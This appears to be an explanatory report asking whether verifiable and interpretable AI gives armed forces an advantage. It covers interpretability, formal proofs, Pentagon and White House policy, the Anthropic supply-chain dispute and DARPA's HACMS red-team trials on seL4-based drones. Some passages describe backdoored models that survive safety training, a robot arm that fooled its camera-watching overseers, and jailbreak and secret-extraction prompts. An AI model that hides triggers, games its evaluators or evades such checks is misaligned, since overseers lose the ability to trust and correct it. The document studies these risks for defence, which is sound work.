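# Does verifiable and interpretable AI give a military advantage?

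## The claim and what would count as a military advantage

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, plan supply, steer drones and aircraft, and draft paperwork. Many of the newer systems are neural networks. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples, rather than writing the program rule by rule. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, explains that an engineer can trace the logic of ordinary software and check what it will do, but nobody can do the same by reading a network that may hold trillions of learned numbers.

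Researchers are trying to close that gap in two ways, by proving mathematically what a system will and will not do and by interpreting a network's internal workings. Some strategists argue that an armed force with these tools will fight better than one whose AI is opaque even to its makers. Others reply that speed of adoption matters more, that proofs and explanations fail against a deceptive enemy, or that rivals will soon copy any gain.

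### Interpretability, explanation and proof

"Interpretable", "explainable" and "verifiable" describe different properties, though writers on military AI often treat them as one. A network that labels drone pictures "tank" or "no tank" can illustrate the differences.

Interpretability means examining the network's internal workings to understand how it produces that label. An analyst might find, for instance, that the internal signal for "tank" correlates more closely with track marks in mud than with the vehicle. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* likens the field to medical imaging because both give a readable picture of otherwise hidden processes.

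An explanation is what the system shows or tells its user about why it gave an output, such as a highlighted patch of the picture or a sentence about a gun turret. It may not match the system's computation at all. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, compares such an explanation to a parent's story that reindeer brought the presents, which leaves the child content but misinformed.

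Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. If *f* is the model, *X* the range of inputs and *P* the property, the proof establishes that

*P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds for all *x* in *X*.

For the tank network, a common choice of property is stability around one photograph, *x*₀. The proof then shows that the network gives the same label to *x*₀ and to every picture in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than a small amount ε. The proof covers all of these pictures, whereas a test would only sample some of them. If the network mislabels *x*₀, the proof guarantees the same wrong label for all of them. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, and an enemy who throws a net over the tank changes the picture by far more than ε. For much military work, nobody knows how to write a complete specification, which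 is the precise statement of what a system must do; for example, no formula defines "every picture of a tank".

A system can have any one of these properties without the others. Engineers might prove that a flight controller never exceeds a given bank angle and still not know why it banks when it does. A chatbot can give fluent reasons for every answer without any proof that they are correct.

Assurance is the broader term, meaning justified confidence, from proofs, tests or inspection, that a system will behave as intended. Armed forces today get most of their assurance from test and evaluation, the official process by which a defence ministry measures a system before and during use. Another source is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. Engineers then need to prove things only about the monitor.

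Alignment, in the narrow sense CNAS uses, is the degree to which a system pursues the objectives its operators intend. CNAS points out that the lexicon of the AI office at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) defines it differently, as whether a model's outputs represent human preferences or values. The difference matters because a Pentagon strategy discussed below accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" but does not specify which definition applies.

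"Military AI" is a loose term. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems into decision support, weapons, support for operations such as logistics, and office work, and argues that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. The same caution applies to claims of benefit. One of the paper's examples, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines image recognition, text analysis, alerts triggered by users' rules, and a chat interface for questions. A proof about the alert rules looks feasible because a person wrote them, but a proof about the chat interface would need a specification of a good answer. Evidence that verification helps in an aircraft's flight control is therefore weak evidence that it would help in a system that advises a general, and vice versa.

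### Four routes from assurance to advantage

Verifying an AI system or interpreting its internals can help an armed force only by changing how systems behave or how people use them. Such assurance might do this in four ways, and each needs its own comparison.

Verifiable and interpretable AI could give an advantage by making military systems harder to hack. Verified software is proved to lack whole classes of flaw that an intruder could otherwise use, and a well-understood model may resist adversarial attacks, which are inputs or changes to the surroundings that an opponent picks to make a model fail. The Federation of American Scientists adds two attacks specific to language models: prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and prompts that draw out secrets it memorised in training. To test this, evaluators could give equally skilled attackers the same time and access to two versions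 of one system, with and without the verified parts. They would count the break-ins and, more importantly, record what each one let the attackers do to the mission. The attackers must be free to target whatever the proof doesn't cover, as a real enemy would.

If the advantage comes through adoption, commanders who trust a system put it into service sooner and give it more to do. A test would compare programmes or units that have equally capable systems but differ in whether they have the assurance evidence, and would record the date of first use and the share of missions on which people rely on the system. This is hard to arrange because armed forces seldom field two equal systems for an experiment, and because trust can also come from a good service record, a respected colleague's word, or an order.

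Explanations open an operator route. The hope is that a person who sees the reasons for a recommendation will accept the sound ones and overrule the rest, and so avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Here a proper experiment is possible. Assign operators at random to work with or without the explanation, keep the model the same, and score both accuracy and time. The scores must separate the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no judgement, the model is right with probability *p*, and an operator who rejects its answer picks the other one. Suppose also that the explanation merely makes people more trusting, so that they accept right and wrong answers alike more often, by the same amount *d*. Then the share of correct decisions changes by

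*d*(2*p* − 1).

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, that is a gain of 0.8*d*. If an enemy's decoys reduce its accuracy to 40 per cent, the same explanation causes a loss of 0.2*d*. An experiment that used only friendly data would show only the gain.

The last route is detecting faults that someone planted or that training produced by accident. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Testing outputs alone can therefore miss faults that inspecting a model's internals might find. To test this, one team plants faults in some of a batch of models, and a second team inspects the batch without knowing which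 models are faulty. Their results are compared with those of a third team that spends the same budget on ordinary testing. The comparison includes false alarms as well as faults found, because a false alarm can keep a sound model out of use.

### The case for

The oldest of the main arguments concerns adoption. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan US body, warned that if AI systems often malfunction, or do serious harm by behaving unpredictably, leaders will refuse to adopt them, operators will avoid them, and the systems will lose both their funding from Congress and the support of the public. On this view, unreliability harms an armed force both when a system fails and when people leave reliable systems switched off as a result.

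The commission's warning is about reliability, and a machine can gain a reputation for reliability without anyone understanding how it works. The Federation of American Scientists, which quotes the warning in a memo, argues that understanding still matters because leaders cannot know in advance whether a black-box network will work in untested conditions. Opacity therefore becomes the obstacle to high-stakes use. By the companies' own projections, reliable understanding of model internals could take five to ten years, whereas some experts expected systems with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both guesses are right, a government will have to choose between fielding powerful systems that it does not understand and holding them back while others go ahead. Earlier investment in interpretability would make that choice less difficult.

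The memo's proposals show how much work the field still has to do. It asks federal buyers to prefer more interpretable systems and to count a lack of understanding as part of a system's price. Buyers would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memo concedes is currently difficult to define. It also concedes that interpretability has sceptics and that a sound strategy needs other tools too. Interpretability research could deliver cleaner correction of outdated facts, removal of memorised secrets and better defence against malicious prompts, but the memo does not claim that any armed force has these benefits yet.

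Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) make a bolder version of the claim in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, which The Wall Street Journal (2025) published on 1 December. They argue that there is no trade-off, because alignment research makes systems more capable as well as safer, and that whoever solves alignment problems will therefore win the race. They complain that the Pentagon buys raw capability, under contracts worth up to $200 million each, without a comparable investment in keeping the systems steerable and secure. They want those contracts to reserve computing resources for interpretability, for shutdown procedures that a system cannot bypass, and for the removal of hidden triggers. They also say that China already treats control as part of the race.

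They offer little support for their central claim. They cite the F-16 fighter, which they say succeeded because of its strict design constraints, and note that most major laboratories have adopted techniques that began as alignment work. The second point gives the claim some support, because companies in a hurry do not usually adopt methods that only slow them down. But those methods make a model follow instructions, and their adoption does not show that proofs or internal inspection are also worth the effort. The authors run AE Studio, which does alignment research, and they are asking the government to fund that kind of work.

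CNAS makes the most developed argument. It argues that capability has been the main limit on military AI until now, and that trust will become the main limit as models improve. Organisations restrict what a system can access and do when they do not fully trust it. For example, an intelligence model sees only some of the data, a planning model has no authority to execute a plan, and a model for cyber operations runs in a closed environment under human supervision. Each restriction makes the system less useful, since an intelligence model does better work with more data and a cyber model is most effective with direct access to the internet. An armed force with good grounds for confidence in its models could lift the restrictions and make fuller use of them, while a rival with equally capable models and no such grounds would have to keep the restrictions or accept the risk of lifting them.

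The paper argues that ordinary testing will not supply those grounds, because misalignment differs from unreliability. Greater capability makes an unreliable targeting system more accurate, but it makes a system that has learned to seek the wrong targets better at finding them. Misalignment can also go unnoticed during development. In one experiment the paper cites, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot arm for grasping an object, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. In another, a program learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and went right. Conditions change often in war, and current training also discourages some of what military work requires. Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and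 harmless, while military work requires secrecy, deception and force, but only when authorised.

The paper explains well why the problem exists, but it is weaker as a forecast of who wins. It acknowledges that the worst behaviour so far has appeared in contrived laboratory scenarios more than in real use, and critics have called some of those scenarios unrealistic. It also argues that the side with better assurance will have the edge because trust will be the limit, which assumes that the other side respects that limit. A government can decide to lift the restrictions anyway and accept the accidents, and in January 2026 the Pentagon came close to announcing that it would.

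### The case against

The Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January under Secretary Pete Hegseth's name, calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era."

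The memorandum backs the slogan with orders. The newest commercial models must reach the force within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to keep up that pace becomes a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing, evaluation and certification, and a new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Progress reports must include deployment speed and the length of each improvement cycle. The pace-setting projects include AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

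The strategy rests on a serious argument that learning should continue after a system enters service. Operators send back feedback within days, and developers release updates faster than the enemy can adapt. If that works, a force that fields early also finds early the faults that matter in practice, which a test team might never have thought of, while a force that waits for proof learns more slowly and fields an older model. A 30-day cycle is especially awkward for assurance tied to a particular model, because a six-month inspection cannot fit inside it and the result may lapse with the next version. Run-time assurance suits the cycle better because the monitor can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

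How well the argument holds depends on the kind of failure. When errors are frequent, visible and do little harm, as with a poor summary of a long document, people can learn a lot from using the system. But a backdoor waiting for its trigger, or a weakness that an enemy is saving for the first day of a war, produces no errors until it is used, so months of trouble-free operation would not reveal it. The memorandum is an order, and it ranks the two risks without estimating either.

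Hill, who teaches management at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer who directs fires at the Army's cyber command, make a different objection. They expect advanced AI to be most valuable exactly where people cannot follow it. Their example is Move 37 in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Go masters first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. If a program's best ideas come from patterns that no human has learned, then the more original a recommendation is, the less of it a commander will understand and the less any explanation can convey in the time available. A commander who insists on understanding will reject the best moves and may lose to one who does not. As evidence that this insistence can slow decisions, they cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders took time to question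 the system's logic before acting on its advice.

Hill and Blair look for another source of justified trust rather than concluding that commanders should simply obey. They borrow their method from field artillery, where a gun fires only after independent calculations of its aim agree within a tolerance. Several AIs from different developers would work on the same problem. If the AIs agreed, the commander would receive the recommendation, and if not, humans would scrutinise it. The method's weak point is independence, because models trained on much the same data can make the same mistake. CNAS also favours using one model to check another, but only if the checker is competitive with the first model and independent of it.

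Their evidence comes from games, in which the rules are fixed and the final score shows who was right. War has no such check, and a plan may be baffling because it is bad. Even so, the argument seriously weakens the case for the operator route, at least for novel advice under time pressure. It mostly doesn't affect the other routes. Proving that the software delivering a recommendation has no memory errors, or searching the model for a backdoor, happens before deployment and doesn't require anyone to explain the recommendation during battle.

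### One directive, both demands

Five months after the January strategy, President Trump signed a directive that requires both speed and assurance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, replaces a Biden administration memorandum and has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under assurance, every system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system does so in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct.

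The memorandum's fourth definition, steerability, is the ability to shape "the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to alignment and hard to demonstrate without some way to see inside the system. Yet the memorandum does not define interpretability or explanation, and it does not specify what evidence would show that a system is steerable. It gives agencies 120 days both to speed up the purchase of new models and to submit standard methods for testing them, but it does not require the methods to be ready before the models are bought.

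Readers disagree about whether the memo puts speed or safeguards first. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both, with no trade-off between them. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who formerly worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the text and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds a decisive shift from governance first to speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the language on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service. The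 text supports Nguyen's reading, but whether practice does will depend on what agencies do when a promising model arrives before anyone has tested it.

One clause under assurance concerns suppliers more than models. It requires that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on. Horowitz and Nguyen both connect the memorandum's contract terms to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

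According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that on 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

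Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different statutes, in court. In August the California court struck one down. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the open contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient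 that the company trains the model and could in theory push updates.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending in late November. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for war activities (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

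CNAS traces the quarrel partly to different views of how to handle reliability and alignment in military use, but much of it depends on who writes the specification. If reliability means performing as required, a model that refuses a lawful order has failed when the government alone sets the requirements, but is working as described when the supplier may also set limits and has stated them in advance. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) presents the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Better mathematics would not settle that concern, because even a proof that a deployed copy of Claude is the one the government approved would leave the worry about the next update.

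### What the gain must survive

Military advantage is a gain in military results relative to an opponent, after accounting for the cost and delay of obtaining it. Results are missions completed, losses avoided, or time saved on decisions where speed matters. Wide adoption and operator approval are not results. Hegseth's strategy orders officials to track deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but only mission impact comes close to measuring results.

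The definition can take the form of a sum. Let *g*(*t*) be the extra results per month that a force gets from the assured version of a system, compared with having no such system, against an opponent who responds as well as he can. Let *u*(*t*) be the same figure for the version without assurance. Assurance delays entry into service by *D* months and costs *c*, which stands for the results that the same money would have bought elsewhere. Both versions go out of use at month *L*. The net gain from assurance is then

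*N* = ∫ from *D* to *L* of *g*(*t*) d*t* − ∫ from 0 to *L* of *u*(*t*) d*t* − *c*.

To illustrate the effect of delay with invented figures, suppose a system serves for 24 months before a successor replaces it, and assurance takes up the first six. The assured version has 18 months left, so it must deliver a third more per month to match the unassured version's total, before counting the cost of assurance. If successors arrive every 12 months, it must deliver twice as much per month. If they arrive every six, it never enters service. The case for assurance is stronger if the unassured version can fail badly, because a single fleet-wide compromise in the opening week of a war can make *u*(*t*) sharply negative when results matter most.

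The opponent affects the sum through *g* and *u*. A defence that works against last year's attack is of little use if the enemy can switch to attacking an unprotected part of the system within a week. If both sides adopt a method from the same published paper, both forces may become safer without either gaining an advantage. A lead of a few weeks may be enough to matter during a war, but in peacetime even a lead of a few months can disappear before a crisis begins.

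## Attack trials on software proved correct

Between 2013 and 2017, professional hackers working for the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) attacked a small drone and a helicopter before and after engineers rebuilt the aircraft's software around parts mathematically proved correct. This is close to the comparison needed to test whether verified systems are harder to hack. The proofs covered ordinary software, not neural networks, but every AI model runs on ordinary software, and an intruder who controls that software can alter the model, feed it false data or ignore its output.

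### Proving a program correct

The most heavily verified part of the rebuilt vehicles was seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware fully and keeps programs separate from each other, so one flaw in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the functions that need that much control, and it has about 10,000 lines of C code.

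A proof needs a specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts seL4's simplest specification at about 3,000 lines. It describes what each operation may do but not how. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the scheduler, which decides what the processor works on next. In simplified form, its specification is to pick any task that is ready to run, or else to sit idle. The C code that does this efficiently takes hundreds of lines.

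The verifiers also need a model of the machine, a mathematical account of what each C statement does to the computer's memory. With both in hand they can state the main theorem. If *A* is the specification and *C* the code, then for every program *u* that runs on the kernel,

behaviours(*C*, *u*) ⊆ behaviours(*A*, *u*).

The code does only what the specification permits, though it may do less. For example, if the specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory, neither does the code. To prove this, the verifiers take any state of the code and a matching state of the specification. They show that whatever the code does next, the specification allows a step after which the two states match again. So if the states match when the kernel starts, they will always match.

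The proof consists of about 20,000 smaller theorems. Many have the form {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* is true before the code *C* runs, *Q* is true afterwards. One of them is that if the kernel's memory holds no references to missing objects, swapping two access rights doesn't create any.

People could not reliably check so much reasoning by eye, so they write it as a script for a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic. seL4's verifiers used one called Isabelle/HOL. It rejects a mistaken step whoever wrote it, so a sceptic needs to examine only the specification, the assumptions and the small core of the checker. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) warns that people can still make serious mistakes in auditing these.

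Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct, with about 480,000 lines of proof. The team spent another nine person-years on its tools. Klein and colleagues count 18 person-years for all the seL4-specific proofs completed over the years. A similar microkernel without proofs took six person-years, so the verified one took a little over three times as much work. It was only slightly slower than an unverified competitor, taking 227 processor cycles rather than 206 to pass a message between two programs.

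The theorem holds only if its assumptions are true, including that the hardware behaves as the model describes. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides by the seL4 team, lists further gaps. The kernel's start-up code was not yet verified, so the proof assumed that code and specification match at the start. The model simplified the memory hardware. The proofs also did not rule out timing channels, which leak one program's secrets to another through how long operations take. Timing was still a research topic in July 2026, when Sison (2026) presented work on it in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

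CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves a program's meaning. Fisher and colleagues recount how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware, which people had assumed was correct. Six processor-years of testing found no translation errors in the proved middle of the compiler, although such errors turned up in every other compiler he tested.

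### A drone and a helicopter under attack

The air team in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme worked on a commercial quadcopter, whose software anyone could inspect, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself but has room for two pilots. DARPA assumed that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but had no physical access to the vehicles. It concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy could use the same attack against many vehicles at once.

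The hackers, called the Red Team, first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere.

The builders then had three phases of 18 months each. In the first they replaced most of the quadcopter's software, using a language called Ivory that makes whole classes of memory error impossible. The new version had about 80,000 lines of what the programme called high-assurance code. It had not yet regained every function of the original, with only about 80 per cent of the satellite-guided route-following in place. The team proved three properties of the whole system:

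- The software never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, which blocks the many attacks that depend on such errors.
- The quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or that lacks the right credentials.
- Every properly formed and authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller, which acts on it.

The Red Team had another six weeks with the source code and documents, and failed to break in by radio.

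The second phase was harder for the defenders. The builders put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer, which handles communications and route plans, and divided the machine into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran the Linux operating system with an unverified camera application, which represented old software that is too expensive for real programmes to replace. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter similarly. This time DARPA also gave the Red Team administrator's rights inside the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded.

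In six weeks, the team neither broke in remotely nor escaped the partition. When the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight, it wrecked the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new code.

In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a route in Arizona while two attacks ran on board, one from rogue camera software and one from a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. By then the helicopter also had a geofence, a form of run-time assurance that keeps the aircraft inside a set area. Fisher and colleagues report that the builders proved the geofence software correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering.

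On the helicopter's mission computer, only the kernel came close to being "functionally correct", the standard DARPA set out to meet. The other parts had weaker assurance or none, as Klein and colleagues explain. Accounts of these trials still often describe the aircraft's software as proved.

| Part of the mission computer | Assurance | What the design limits |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code matches its specification | Keeps the other parts separate |
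| Communications, cryptography and mission manager | Ivory rules out memory errors and crashes, with no proof that the code does the right thing | An intruder elsewhere cannot alter these parts |
| Network software | Careful engineering in ordinary C | An intruder can tamper with messages but cannot forge encrypted commands |
| Camera software on Linux | None; the builders expected it to have flaws | An intruder can send false data to the mission manager but cannot leave the partition |

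The argument that these parts together make a secure aircraft remained informal, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their tools did not yet prove the whole system secure. They report that the small proved core still let Boeing engineers with no training in formal methods make a much larger system highly resistant to attack.

### What the Red Team's failure means

Six weeks of failure by one skilled team is modest evidence by itself. Suppose that a fraction *p* of comparable teams would succeed in the same time. If *n* independent teams all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is

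1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After one team fails, *p* could still be as high as 95 per cent. Ten independent failures would lower that limit to 26 per cent. HACMS ran several rounds, but they were not independent trials by different teams. *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), in which two Army officers and a retired one urge wider use of these methods, adds that hackers at the DEF CON conference later attacked the quadcopter and also failed. The article goes too far in claiming that HACMS "proved unequivocally" that the vehicles could be protected.

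Confidence in the software has to come mostly from the proofs, which cover attacks that nobody tried. The trial was useful for testing the assumptions behind the proofs. An attacker with full knowledge of the design is well placed to expose a false assumption, for example by finding a connection between partitions that the designers forgot, and Klein and colleagues describe this as one purpose of the exercise. Six weeks without such a discovery makes the assumptions more believable for these two vehicles as configured. A different camera, processor or radio would bring new assumptions.

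The before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of proof from that of good engineering. The original quadcopter had almost no security. Fisher and colleagues suspect that its manufacturer cared more about making sure that someone could always control it. The builders added authentication, changed the processor, rewrote the code and split the system into partitions in the same overhaul. An unverified kernel with the same authentication and partitions might have survived the same six weeks. Testing a third version with the new design but without the proofs would have helped to settle this, but the published accounts don't describe one.

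The trial did not cover several ways of defeating a drone. The quadcopter's third property applies only to messages that reach it, and jamming can block them. DARPA excluded attacks on the hardware and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The builders assumed that nobody could guess the encryption keys. A specification can also be unwise even when the software is proved to meet it. An enemy who captured a ground station with its keys could send properly authenticated commands, and the third property would guarantee that the quadcopter obeyed them. Some serious military software failures, such as the clock error in a Patriot missile battery in 1991, happened without anyone attacking the software.

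The loss of the camera application matters most for military AI. A neural network that recognises vehicles would probably run in a partition like the one that held it. If so, the proofs would stop an intruder there from crashing the aircraft, but the intruder could still cut off the network's images or change its output. A reconnaissance drone that returns safely without its pictures has still failed its mission. HACMS measured whether the vehicle survived and who controlled it, so its results support a narrower claim than an advantage in battle.

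### The price of a proof

Reusing existing proofs saves some of the work. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new system that fits their design needs person-weeks of proof work instead of person-years, because seL4's proofs already exist and a tool generates the proofs about how the parts connect. The reduction is smaller if the system's security depends on many large components, or if its structure changes while it runs.

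Techniques that take less effort can prove weaker properties. Fisher and colleagues describe a tool at Facebook called INFER that checks each change to the company's phone apps in under ten minutes, but only for two kinds of programming error. Effort and strength of guarantee vary widely between INFER and seL4, which helps to make sense of DARPA's (2025) claim that its tools can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" across nearly all of the Pentagon's existing and future systems. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software to the standard of seL4. The newer claim is plausible only if it refers to particular classes of vulnerability, such as errors in parsers, the code that reads incoming data. DARPA attributes nearly 80 per cent of the flaws in the main public database to parsers, and its tools can generate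 secure parsers automatically.

Proofs also take work to maintain. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, notes in *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024) that people have to rewrite them whenever the code or the specification changes. DARPA set up a 42-month programme called PROVERS to reduce that work and to let ordinary developers use proof tools. DARPA's *PROVERS* page lists a red team and a separate research centre to measure the results. Cofer (2024) of Collins Aerospace, the contractor for one PROVERS project, describes the aim in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* as getting formal methods into the normal development processes of defence companies.

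Later work moves from research vehicles to weapons in service. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* funds projects of about 24 months with each of the armed services to find out how much resilience the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they require. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced in June that the Air Force would use the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft. A 24-month project that began then would end in the middle of 2027. In smaller, 18-month projects, a red team will attack a system before and after the tools go in. These projects repeat the HACMS design and will have the same trouble separating the effect of proof from that of general improvement, unless someone adds the third version that HACMS lacked.

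AI has begun to write the proofs. He et al. trained small language models on the steps of existing seL4 proofs. The model takes the current state of an unfinished proof and generates possible next steps, which Isabelle tries. Other tools repair failed steps and discard any that lead to a claim with a counterexample. The program then continues from the most promising state until it completes the proof or stops without one. If the model invents a theorem, it does little harm because the checker rejects it.

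The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8 per cent. The new system cut experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 per cent on average. The same reduction would bring the 11 person-years spent on seL4's first proof down to a little over three. This estimate is optimistic, because He and colleagues gave the system theorems that people had already stated, in a project whose hardest design decisions had been made. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, one of the companies that worked on HACMS, points out that much of the labour goes into choosing abstractions, analysing requirements and reorganising code when an earlier choice turns out badly.

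Some recent AI agents also do that wider work. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, an undated chapter in the manual of the verification language F\*, describes proof automation as largely a reality since late 2025. Agents wrote a verified memory manager for the programming language OCaml and a verified version of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts internet connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof, and both work with existing software. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could not complete a three-step proof from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages. But those models had about a minute of reasoning and no proof assistant, while the F\* agents wrote new code and its proofs together over a much longer time. The F\* examples are successes that enthusiasts chose to publish, so they show that agents can do such work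 but not how often they fail.

The specification is then the main thing left for people to get right. The F\* chapter warns that agents can produce more than humans can review, and that someone still has to check that what is proved is what was intended. The quadcopter example shows how easily a specification could leave a gap. A quadcopter that ignored every message would satisfy the second property, since it would drop the malformed and unauthenticated ones. Only the third property rules that design out. A reviewer of 100,000 lines of generated proof has to notice when a property like that is missing, because the proof assistant won't flag it.

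### If hacking gets cheaper too

The same advances that help a defender write proofs may help an attacker find flaws. It seems natural that verified software would then become more valuable, but that depends on how much of the system is verified and where the remaining flaws are. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. Suppose that a system has *n* flaws, that any one of them is enough for a break-in, and that an attacker finds each with probability *q* before a battle. The chance of a break-in is then

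1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With 50 flaws before verification and five after it, the chances are as follows.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Break-in with 50 flaws | Break-in with 5 flaws | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 4.9% | 34.6 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 41.0% | 58.5 |
| 50% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 3.1 |

The numbers are invented and real flaws are not independent, but the example illustrates how removing nine-tenths of the flaws at first becomes more valuable as attackers improve, and then almost worthless. A good enough attacker will find one of the five that are left. The HACMS design avoids this problem by limiting what an attacker can do with a flaw. The builders assumed that the camera software had many flaws and made sure that none of them gave access to the flight controls. If that barrier holds, a better attacker in the Linux partition gains no more than the Red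 Team did. A stronger attacker would presumably turn to timing channels, the hardware, stolen keys and mistakes in the specification.

A defender could also use the same AI to find and repair flaws in its own unverified code, which might be quicker than proving anything. The argument for proof is stronger where patches are slow to arrive, however quickly they are written. Mills and colleagues stress that units in a large war may be cut off from communications, and that software with fewer flaws would let them operate for longer without updates.

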